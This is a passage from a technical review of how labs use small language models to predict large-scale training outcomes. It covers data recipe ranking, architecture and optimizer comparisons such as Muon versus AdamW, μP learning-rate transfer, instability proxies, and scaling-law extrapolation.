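Small models can be informative even when they can't do the task. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different sets of training data and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of the largest models, which used 175 times as much compute. On two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and COPA, the correlation was high even for small models that did no better than guessing.

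The agreement weakened at 40 million parameters, with 370 times less compute. It held on four of the test sets but was poor on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. Six of the ten training sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, so they differ far more than a lab's final candidates would. The restricted-range problem applies here too, so the same small models would probably do worse at distinguishing between two filters applied to the same web pages.

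Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to choose individual training documents for the 760-million-parameter model. The chosen documents worked better than random ones whatever the size of the small model, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model used only a quarter of the large model's compute. Choosing documents seems to require a small model closer in size to the large one than ranking very different datasets does.

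### Reasoning tasks

On mathematics and other reasoning tasks, accuracy can mislead even at 1 billion parameters. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems drifted down with more training, while larger models' accuracy rose.

The rBridge method measures a small model's loss on worked solutions to benchmark problems, written by a frontier model. The benchmarks' own answers are often terse or oddly formatted, unlike most pretraining text. On five reasoning benchmarks, the small model's loss was about 75% lower on the frontier model's solutions than on the benchmarks' answers, which suggests that the solutions are more like the text it was trained on. rBridge also gives more weight to tokens that the frontier model gave a high probability, so that the steps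 of the argument count for more than layout and phrasing. Generating the solutions costs less than $10 per benchmark.

Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on the 25 DataDecide recipes, using small models of 3.7 to 98 million parameters. It ordered 80.8% of pairs of recipes correctly and needed at least 100 times less compute than the best older measure to reach the same accuracy. But the test used only two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Koh and colleagues left out the harder benchmarks because even the 1.2-billion-parameter target models had noisy scores on them.

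The rBridge paper also tests harder tasks with larger target models, but not to rank datasets. It follows a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model through training on the same data, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. Across six benchmarks, rBridge scores for the small model explained 87% of the variation in the large model's results on average, compared with 30% for the small model's accuracy. With a 32-billion-parameter target, the figures were 83% and 31%. This shows that rBridge can track progress during training, when both models are improving anyway, which is easier than choosing between recipes.

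Most of the gain came from the written solutions. The 13-billion-parameter target averaged 86.7% without the extra weighting and 87.4% with it.

Koh and colleagues compared only one pair of different datasets at a larger size, where the target models had 7 billion parameters and were each trained on a trillion tokens of one dataset. rBridge correctly identified the better dataset on all five benchmarks. Its predicted score was within 1.5 points of the real one on four benchmarks and 9.7 points too high on CommonsenseQA. Testing one pair of datasets on five benchmarks gives much weaker evidence than testing five pairs.

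### Larger targets

The largest targets in these rankings are far below frontier size. A 1-billion-parameter DataDecide model used about $7\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, and a run of $10^{26}$ FLOPs uses about 140,000 times as much compute. The 80% figure is for a test with about a fiftieth of the target's compute. To keep that ratio for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOPs, a lab would need about $2\times10^{24}$ FLOPs to test each recipe, or ten times SmolLM3's training compute. A lab that uses smaller tests is assuming that their rankings hold at the target's scale, and no published ranking of many recipes covers that gap.

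Work from 2026 has extended the evidence only a little. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests new measures for small models, but for ranking data it still predicts the results of the 1-billion-parameter DataDecide models.

*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuning data on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Seven recipes from a search with a 1.5-billion-parameter model ranked in roughly the same order with the larger model. The published ranks imply that at least 17 of the 21 pairs of recipes (81%) kept their order. The top two switched places, but a lab that chose the small model's top recipe would have lost only 0.02 points at 7 billion parameters.

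*AutoData* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for pretraining. Language models proposed ways to select data, which were then tested on a small model. The selected data gave a lower validation loss than four alternatives in models with 8 to 20 layers, but at 24 layers its loss was about the same as the default data's. The selected data still did better on a set of benchmarks at that size, so it may have kept some advantage, but extrapolating from the smaller models would have overestimated the improvement in loss.

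Larger runs also tend to repeat scarce data. If a lab has a fixed amount of good mathematical text, a small model may see each document once while the target run repeats the whole collection several times. The small test then overstates the value of a small, clean collection in the target run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes shrinking the available data in proportion to the number of training tokens, so that small models repeat it as often as the large one will. It also describes testing every change to the data mixture on a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size, to see the trend.

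Even with matched repetition, the best number of repeats can depend on model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that the ranking of repetition counts can reverse between models that differ in size by only about a factor of two. With text derived from Wikipedia, a 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss after 36 repeats than after 24, but an 80-million-parameter model had a lower loss after 24, by a large margin of 0.139.

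## Comparing architectures and optimizers at small scale

Labs also use small models to test changes to the architecture or to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments of the parameters. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have much the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when their architectures differ. A lab that keeps the training data fixed can therefore rank candidates by loss, which is far less noisy than most benchmark scores.

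The candidates can't share one set of hyperparameters, because a new optimizer may need a very different learning rate from the old one.

### How many settings a small model needs

Lourie and colleagues tested how many hyperparameter settings per model size are needed for a scaling law fitted to small models to predict the results of larger ones. They trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly drawn settings, fitted the law to the best results from models of up to 34 million parameters, and checked it on the larger ones. With 4 settings per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy to fit. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

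The law was already visible without the other refinements, which only made it more precise. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error on the largest models, and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut it by 98%. The method of counting parameters, long a subject of debate, made little difference.

Small models need so many settings tried because only 7.9% of settings come within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including such a setting at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. A 95% chance takes 37 tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. Even this standard is loose, since at about four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is a loss difference of 0.28 nats per token, more than five times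 the gap between the two invented loss curves in the small run.

This much tuning is still practical. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. By these ratios, 256 settings at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters use about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

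### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues then tried their method on a question researchers had already settled. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of blocks that each add their output to a running total. Normalization layers rescale the numbers to keep them from growing or shrinking out of control. The original 2017 transformer normalized the total after each addition (*post-norm*). Later designs instead normalize the input to each block (*pre-norm*). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, and an influential 2019 study still found post-norm better for translation with plentiful data.

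For post-norm, the team trained 511 models at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. For pre-norm, it trained 128 at each size. The comparison used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters, with the 134-million-parameter models accounting for four of those. The team trained about four times as many post-norm models as pre-norm models at the two smaller sizes, so too little tuning is unlikely to explain why post-norm performed worse.

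Post-norm performed worse than the other design at the sizes tested. It was also harder to tune, and even at the larger sizes many of its settings reached about the same poor loss. On several easy benchmarks, accuracy followed the same trend with loss for both designs, so comparing them by loss was reasonable.

The extrapolated result was less clear because it depended on the scaling law's floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Post-norm was predicted to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested when the team let each design have its own floor, but not when both shared one. Small models give little information about the floor, and estimates of it varied widely between samples of 128 runs per size. A small error in the floor can change which design is predicted to win. In the invented pair of curves, the candidate leads by only 0.017 at 1,000 times the compute, so overestimating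 its floor by 0.02 would reverse the order.

The team chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better near the data. Those are sensible reasons, but the team already knew the right answer. A team that didn't know it could have trusted the separate floors and picked post-norm.

### Architecture changes that did not carry over

Published improvements to the transformer often fail to help when someone else tests them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) retested more than 40 of them against a baseline with 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small changes, changes that added parameters or slowed training, or changes first developed in the codebase the team used. One small change, an activation function called SwiGLU, cut the final loss from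 1.838 to 1.789 and is now a standard component.

The team gave almost every variant the baseline's hyperparameters. They argued that a useful change shouldn't need special settings, and that if settings were the problem, at least a few variants would have done well by chance. Their results for the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly, make this less convincing. Its loss after a short run was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 other configurations, and only two improved on the original 2.40. The best, with fewer repetitions and a slightly larger model, reached 2.265. That was still worse than the baseline, but the improvement of 0.135 was larger than SwiGLU's lead over the baseline after the same short run, which was only 0.055. Tuning could easily have changed the result for variants closer to the baseline.

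*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters, again without tuning each one. Six changes beat the baseline's average score on 12 benchmarks by more than two standard deviations of seed noise. Only Softpick (0.9 points better) and HybridNorm (0.7 points better) remained significant after a correction for testing so many changes at once.

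Even two may be too many, because the noise estimate came from three baseline runs. In a separate test with three seeds each, Softpick had a p-value of 0.005, or about 0.10 after multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm's training broke down with all three seeds. The other promising changes that the team tried at this size still beat the baseline, but their ranking at 1.2 billion did little to predict their ranking at 3 billion.

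The study also found an exception to the rule that equal loss means equal ability. Sigmoid attention, which changes how a model weighs earlier tokens, raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the benchmark average from 48% to 32%, close to the score from guessing. This is possibly because its attention weights no longer have to add up to one, so the model may behave differently on short questions than on the long passages it was trained on. A lab that changes attention should run a few benchmarks as well as measure loss.

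### Optimizers and weak baselines

A new optimizer can also look good because the optimizer it was compared with got too little tuning. That optimizer is usually AdamW, which *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) still describes as the standard for language-model pretraining. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients and shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay).

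Muon, the best-known alternative optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients into a matrix $M$ and factors it as $M = P\Sigma Q^{\top}$, where $P$ and $Q$ contain the directions and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. It then discards $\Sigma$ and updates the weights along $PQ^{\top}$, moving them equally far in weak and strong directions.

Several papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these papers had compared against AdamW with a badly chosen learning rate. Correcting the learning rate alone made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, which is as large as the speedup many papers claimed for their new optimizers.

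They then compared AdamW with ten rivals, tuning all of them in three stages:

1. On models of 130 to 520 million parameters, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped.
2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values shift with model size or data, and retuned only those in six further set-ups.
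3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose settings for 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003.

Each rival optimizer's speedup was the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the number the rival used. No speedup exceeded 1.4. Muon's was about 1.3 on small models and 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon no longer improved benchmark scores. A scaling law fitted to the runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

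The results also show how a shortcut can lead researchers to pick the wrong optimizer. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, against 0.1 for AdamW, so giving both the same value puts one at a disadvantage. Some loss curves crossed more than once as the learning rate fell late in training, so comparisons partway through a run are unreliable. The ranking also changed with the amount of data. Muon was best with up to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but two other matrix methods, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times.

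### Carrying a learning rate from a narrow model to a wide one

Tuning a very large model this thoroughly is too expensive, so its settings have to come from smaller models. One way is to fit a formula, as in the third stage above. Another is *maximal update parametrization* (μP), which *Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned into a practical tuning method. μP deals mainly with width, the number of values that each layer passes to the next.

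Each output of a layer is a sum over its $n$ inputs, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Under Adam-type optimizers, one step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. The direction of each change depends on the inputs, so on similar inputs the effects add up instead of cancelling:

$$\Delta y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta w_i\, x_i \approx \eta\, n\, \overline{|x|}.$$

A layer with 16 times as many inputs therefore changes its output 16 times as much at the same learning rate. Dividing the rate by 16 cancels the effect. Suppose a lab wants to move from a width of 256 to 4,096:

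1. It sets up both models by the μP rules. The learning rate of the hidden and output layers falls in proportion to width, while that of the input layer stays fixed because its number of inputs doesn't grow. The rules also change the output layer's starting weights and the scaling of attention scores.
2. It tunes the narrow model and finds, say, a best learning rate of 0.004.
3. It trains the wide model at 0.00025 in the hidden and output layers and 0.004 in the input layer, without any further search.

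*Tensor Programs V* tested μP by carrying settings from a model with about 40 million parameters to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search for settings used 7% as much compute as the large run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The better settings may not explain the whole gap, because the rerun mistakenly used a different kind of attention and had lower numerical precision. In a test on BERT, an older language model, settings tuned on a 13-million-parameter model beat the published settings on a 350-million-parameter model, while copying settings without μP made training diverge.

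The method has limits even in the original paper. Settings for weight decay and dropout, which both help prevent overfitting, don't carry over reliably. Transfer to deeper models worked only with pre-norm, and the small model had to be at least about 256 wide and train for about 5,000 steps.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found a more basic problem: μP's assumption about how the effects of steps add up holds only briefly at the start of training, partly because real batches are large compared with the width. For most of the run, wide and narrow models should change their weights by the same fraction at each step. With AdamW, this fraction settles at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. If the lab divides $\eta$ by 16 and leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, the wide model's steps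 end up a quarter of the right relative size.

Multiplying $\lambda$ by 16 corrected this, and learning rates then transferred well. μP itself mainly gives training a gentler start, which a longer warm-up (a gradual rise in the learning rate) could largely replace.

That correction applies when all the models train on the same amount of data. Labs usually train larger models on more data, and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found transfer less robust in that case. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the shrinkage per step, $\eta\lambda$, should then be inversely proportional to width.

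### Whether Muon's lead shrinks with size

This rule may also explain why Muon's lead fades. Under μP, AdamW's learning rate falls with width, so if a lab keeps $\lambda$ fixed, $\eta\lambda$ falls as the rule requires. Muon's steps already have a standard size, so the learning rate of its hidden layers stays about the same, and so does $\eta\lambda$. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed therefore suits AdamW but hurts Muon more and more as models grow.

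Wen, Hall and colleagues' earlier benchmark may have had this problem. They retuned weight decay with model size for AdamW but not for Muon, because Muon didn't seem to need it at up to 520 million parameters. The table compares estimates of Muon's speed-up over AdamW on models of 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues measured the speed-up in compute, while the other two studies measured it in tokens.

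| Study | How Muon's settings changed with size | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | Fitted learning rate, fixed weight decay | 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Learning rate and shrinkage both reduced with width, as for AdamW | below 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | μP learning rate, shrinkage reduced with width | about 1.4 |
| Wen, Dang and colleagues | Fixed size for each weight matrix and each step | 1.2 to 1.3 |

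The last row comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author as the first row's paper. The team replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the size of each weight matrix constant. Muon's advantage then grew with longer training, and its best learning rate varied by a factor of only 1.4 across widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 for standard AdamW and Muon. At 8 billion parameters, this version of Muon reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the team had chosen both sets of hyperparameters by hand.

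Settings can easily create or hide a lead of this size. Qiu and colleagues note that because loss falls so slowly with compute, a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. To check their settings, they halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay on the larger models. This never improved the result for any optimizer.

Evidence from much larger runs now favors Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on a 72-billion-parameter model, with 8 billion parameters active for each token, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW while using twice the batch size, and its loss had no sudden jumps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers used Muon for pretraining. Adoption doesn't prove a speed-up, but a lab that rejected Muon in 2025 because of the forecast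 for 7 billion parameters would probably have made a mistake.

Which optimizer is better also depends on whether a lab is limited by data or time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on small language models when the researchers compared training time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of it. Muon also did worse without tuning. With one randomly chosen setting for each optimizer, Muon's expected regret was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

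### Provoking large-model failures in small models

Small runs at ordinary settings tend to miss failures like HybridNorm's breakdown at 3 billion parameters. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some such failures also appear in small models if the learning rate is high enough. They trained models at rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and reproduced two problems known from large runs.

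In one type of training instability, attention scores grow until each token attends to only one other token. Normalizing the inputs to attention (qk-layernorm) fixes this, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model with the fix trained well even at a learning rate of 0.3. In another type, the model's raw output scores drift towards very negative values late in training, and a small penalty on the drift prevents it. Both fixes came from large models and worked equally well on small ones, so a lab can test a new fix on a small model at low cost.

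The team also used small models to predict a failure in a larger one. Every run in which the largest attention score exceeded 10,000 had diverged. From a curve fitted to smaller models, they predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed that score at a learning rate of 0.01 without qk-layernorm. The model diverged when they trained it with those settings.

This kind of test can also keep a good idea from being rejected. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a method closely related to qk-layernorm gained 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But they trained every model at a learning rate of 0.0003, where the method's protection against high learning rates has little chance to help.

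Wortsman and colleagues found that sensitivity to the learning rate increases with model size. This finding and Lourie and colleagues' figures of 7.9% and 28.1% can both be true. Lourie and colleagues counted settings close to the best, whereas Wortsman and colleagues averaged the extra loss over a thousandfold range of learning rates, which mostly reflects how badly training goes at rates that are far too high. A larger model can have more good settings and still fail more badly outside them, so a lab should find out how close its chosen learning rate is to rates at which training fails.

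### Judging someone else's comparison

Most labs read far more small-scale comparisons than they run. Before acting on one, a lab can check the following:

1. **Equal tuning.** Find out how many settings each method got and whether the best value lay inside the range searched. If it lay at the edge, the search stopped too early. Settings copied from an older paper count as no tuning.
2. **Several sizes.** Two sizes always fit a straight line, so look for at least three, spread over a factor of ten or more in parameters.
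3. **The trend in speed-up.** Convert each loss gap into the extra compute or data the baseline would need, because gaps in loss tend to shrink as both methods approach the floor. A method with speed-ups of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.25 at three sizes is a worse bet for a much larger run than one that stays at 1.2, although it wins at every size tested. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) warns that fitting loss to compute alone can hide such a decline, because it merges model size and data into one number.
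4. **Settings at the largest size.** If the lead fades, check whether anyone halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay there. If not, the fading may come from the settings.
5. **Finished runs.** Compare final losses after the learning rate has fallen, with about as many tokens per parameter as the target run will use.
6. **Noise.** Compare the lead with the difference between repeated runs of the baseline, and be stricter if the authors tested many ideas and reported the best.

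## Extrapolating training loss with scaling laws

A comparison at several small sizes shows whether a candidate's lead is growing or shrinking. Before paying for a target run, a lab also needs to estimate how much of the lead will remain at full size. The usual method is to fit a scaling law to the small runs and extend the curve to that size.

### The two formulas

The most widely used law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla. It gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

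$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink. All five constants come from a fit, and they hold only for one architecture, one data mix and one training method.

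*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of the scaling law for simulations, with $E = 1.69$, $A = B = 400$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.31$. With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of $1.69 + 0.65 + 0.26 = 2.60$. Doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.05, and doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.13.

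If a lab uses the best combination of $N$ and $D$ for each compute budget $C$, the last two terms shrink at the same rate and merge into one:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $A$ and $\alpha$ are different numbers from those in the first formula. The new exponent is $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the first formula's exponents. With Chinchilla's values of 0.34 and 0.28, it is about 0.15, so ten times the compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 30%. The second formula is often enough to compare two recipes, but a lab needs the first to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more data.

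### From small runs to a forecast

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, set out a procedure for testing new architectures on a public platform. With their choices as the example, a fit goes as follows:

1. Choose the compute budgets. ArchSpace uses five, from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, each about three times the one before.
2. Choose the sizes. At each budget, take four to six model sizes and give the smaller models more tokens, so that every run uses the same compute.
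3. Tune each size, for example with four learning rates and four batch sizes in every combination.
4. Train every model until its learning rate has finished falling.
5. Fit the formula to the best loss from each size and budget. The usual fitting method gives outliers less weight than ordinary least squares would.
6. Predict some larger runs that played no part in the fit. If the predictions are good, extend the curve to the target's compute.

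The tuning takes most of the compute. One run at each of the five budgets uses $1.44 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs in total, about a sixth of the compute for ArchSpace's next test, which trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens. The full search needs 64 to 96 times as many runs, or as much compute as training 10 to 15 of those larger models.

ArchSpace lets researchers reuse the baseline's settings when the new architecture is similar. Reusing them makes the tuning unequal. It can also leave only five losses to determine the three constants $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$, so a bad fit can easily go unnoticed.

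Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models to find out which fitting choices matter. They recommend using at least five models, and several small ones may be better than one large one because any single run can be an outlier. They also recommend including losses from partway through training, but not from the first 10 billion tokens. For some model families, excluding those early losses cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Losses from partway through training can improve an estimate of one recipe's curve, but they are still unreliable for ranking two recipes, as in the optimizer comparisons.

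### Efficiency gain as a test for promotion

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes how the company uses scaling laws to decide which changes to include in its recipe. The researchers train a scaling ladder of models. The number of layers determines each model's shape, and every model in a comparison is trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. The researchers fit a scaling law to the baseline's ladder, train the ladder again with the proposed change, and compare the results. Accepted changes become part of the next baseline.

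They compare in units of compute. If $f$ is the baseline's fitted law and the candidate reaches a loss $L'$ with compute $C'$, the *efficiency gain* is

$$\text{EG} = \frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'} = \frac{1}{C'}\left(\frac{A}{L'-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The numerator is the compute the baseline would need to reach the candidate's loss. A gain of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute than the candidate.

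Take an invented baseline with the law $L = 1.8 + 0.8\,C^{-0.1}$, and an invented candidate that the lab has trained at two sizes.

| Compute $C$ | Baseline's loss | Candidate's loss | Compute the baseline needs to match it | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.517 | 2.500 | 3.80 | 1.27 |
| 300 | 2.252 | 2.250 | 315 | 1.05 |

The candidate has lower loss at both sizes, but its compute advantage shrinks from 27% at $C = 3$ to 5% at $C = 300$. Its lead in loss falls from 0.017 to 0.002. If its compute gain had stayed at 1.27, the lead would still have fallen, but only to 0.011.

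If the gain keeps falling at the same rate for each tenfold increase in compute, it will reach 1 at about $C = 1{,}000$. A lab planning a run at $C = 10{,}000$ should then drop the idea, unless the gain is shrinking because of badly scaled settings, as may have happened with Muon. Before deciding, the lab should check the trend with a third run at about $C = 30$.

Microsoft AI says it tests at several scales because the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often diminish as the compute budget grows.

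### Counting operations or hours

One of Microsoft AI's examples concerns *mixture-of-experts* layers, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Microsoft AI's model alternates between layers with 512 experts, eight of which process each token, and layers without experts. The more common design puts experts in every layer.

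The researchers compared this interleaved design with two versions that had 384 experts in every layer. The table gives the two versions' efficiency gains over the interleaved design, averaged over several kinds of test text, with code weighted most heavily.

| Design | Gain in FLOPs | Gain in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, one of them used by every token | 1.03 | 0.82 |

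The second version is slightly better in FLOPs than the interleaved design Microsoft AI chose, but it is clearly worse in time, because the interleaved design takes 82% as long to reach the same loss.

Microsoft AI usually compares designs by FLOPs, because engineers have spent years speeding up established designs and a new one can look slow for reasons that more engineering would remove. In this case the company cared about training on its existing chips and software, so it chose by time. The choice of unit can change which design wins, so a lab should make it before seeing the results.

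The comparison used models with up to 2.6 billion active parameters (those that process a given token). The final model has 35 billion and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. If the largest test model was trained on the usual 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, it used roughly a thousandth of the final run's pretraining compute. The extrapolation is still large, although the ladder makes it easier to judge.

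Extrapolation over such distances can fail, as it did in an earlier project at Microsoft AI. The researchers used small models to design two data mixes, one with about 50% code and one with much more science and mathematics. As intended, the science-heavy mix gave small models a lower loss on held-out science text. The researchers then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix, for about 20 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, each run used about 14 times SmolLM3's compute. The science-heavy mix led early on, but the code-heavy mix overtook it about halfway through, even on science text.

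The researchers suspect the cause was two sources of high-quality but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other. The small models apparently benefited from this text, while the large ones needed more variety. Microsoft AI now also looks at how each mix's results change with scale. In a later search, the best mix still ranked first when tested with 2.8 times as much compute. That is encouraging, but a final run typically uses far more than 2.8 times the compute of a test.

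### A forecast within 0.2%

The open-model project Marin accurately forecast the loss of a large training run, using a recipe designed for such forecasts. Its Delphi suite, released in May 2026, contains models trained with $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs. Marin fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 600 billion tokens. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the predicted value.

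To achieve this, Marin kept nearly everything except scale fixed:

- Every model had the same type of architecture and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.
- The data was always the same mix of web text, code and mathematical writing.
- The optimizer was the same, and it held the size of each weight matrix constant, so there was no weight decay to adjust.
- The learning rate always rose over the first 10% of training and fell over the last 20%. A formula set its peak according to the scale of the run.

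The small models and the large one therefore lay on a single curve. A lab can't expect the same accuracy from small models it trained for other purposes. The recipe is also designed for the lowest loss at each compute budget, so a developer that trains a smaller model for longer, to make it cheaper to run, needs a forecast for a different combination of $N$ and $D$.

Forecast accuracy also depends on the range of compute that the small runs cover. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers remove the largest of the small runs from a related fit for a later stage of training. The forecasts for runs of $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOPs get worse after the first removal, and the fit collapses after further removals.

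One forecast within 0.2% doesn't show that the typical error is that small. More such forecasts are appearing. For example, Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reports Marin's forecast of a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts run with the same compute.

### Why careful fits disagree

The two most influential scaling-law papers disagree on how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that data should grow in proportion to $N^{0.74}$, where $N$ is the number of model parameters, so a model ten times larger would get 5.5 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow about equally, which led to the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If the 2022 conclusion is right, a lab that followed the 2020 advice would train too large a model on too little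 data.

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, review the attempts to explain the disagreement. Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced both results by changing a few details, including how the learning rate rose at the start of training, which parameters counted towards a model's size, and how the other hyperparameters were set. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce one of Hoffmann and colleagues' fits but couldn't recover the published law. They also found that the original paper's claims were inconsistent with its description of the set-up. Their corrected fit still supported the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

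Details like these can matter because their effect may change with model size. If an error raises every loss by the same percentage for two recipes, their ranking stays the same. But an error that is larger for small models changes the slope of the fitted curve, and extrapolating to larger models magnifies the resulting error.

Few papers give readers enough information to find such errors. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a numerical law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and only 19 provided analysis code. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or FLOPs. Only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

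The fitting method can also introduce errors. Many labs, including Meta and DeepSeek, have trained several model sizes at each compute budget, drawn a parabola through the losses, and taken its lowest point as the best size. Czech and colleagues showed that this can give the wrong answer even on data without noise, because the true curve is lopsided unless $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. On the published runs for Meta's Llama 3, the parabola method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full formula. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the training budget, which is more than the invented candidate saves at $C = 300$. A lab that allocates compute well for one recipe and badly for the other could easily mistake the resulting difference in loss for an improvement in the recipe.

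Hoffmann and colleagues' formula may itself be wrong in places. It assumes that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that model size and data reinforce each other, and they added an exponent $k$ to allow for this:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}.$$

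They fitted both formulas to two collections of training runs and then predicted the losses of larger models trained on more data. They repeated the fits using only the least compute-intensive runs, which took between a tenth and about a fifth of the compute. The table gives the average error.

| Runs used for the fit | Hoffmann's formula | With the exponent $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Collection 1, all sizes | 2.5% | 2.3% |
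| Collection 1, cheapest runs | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| Collection 2, all sizes | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Collection 2, cheapest runs | 14.6% | 1.2% |

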